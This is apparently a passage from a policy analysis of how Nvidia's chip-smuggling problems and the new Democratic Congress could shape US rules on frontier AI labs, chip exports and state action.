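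But smuggling is imperfect evidence about self-policing at the labs. Export controls are already binding law, backed by investigators and penalties, and chips reached China anyway. The episode may discredit trust in companies, but it also shows that a law achieves little when the authorities enforce it badly. Lau and colleagues write that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Such contact should worry anyone designing a regulator for frontier labs at least as much as Huang's honesty does.

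Nvidia's failures also concern what buyers did with a product after it left the company. A lab that tests agents controls the machines and the logs and decides whether to begin, so it has fewer excuses than Nvidia. Evidence that Nvidia could not police its customers is therefore of little use in judging whether OpenAI can police its own experiments.

### What the midterms change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will choose the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas and decide which bills get a hearing. Labs and suppliers can therefore expect to produce many more documents about safety incidents and chip sales, whether or not Congress passes a bill. Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists even before Huang testified.

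Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, including those of up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members has formed an AI safety caucus, so some Republican votes are available. But Trahan's Republican co-author has not agreed to her changes to the FRONTIER Act, and she may proceed without him. Members also have not decided whether federal rules should override state ones or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI.

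Suppliers and many Republicans want one national standard that preempts state laws, and Democrats could offer it in return for mandatory audits and incident reports. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework. However, CityNews' summary of that framework mentions children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, but not testing of frontier models. Trump would be making a large concession if he accepted mandatory audits.

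Chip rules have better prospects. Before the new Congress convened, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Nvidia may therefore face a stricter export law well before its customers face a law on their experiments.

States may also act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments. They also gained the attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, where officials could bring cases like California's against OpenAI. Many of the winning candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. A state law restricting data centre construction could cost Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft far more than a copy of SB 53, but it would not improve how labs test their models.
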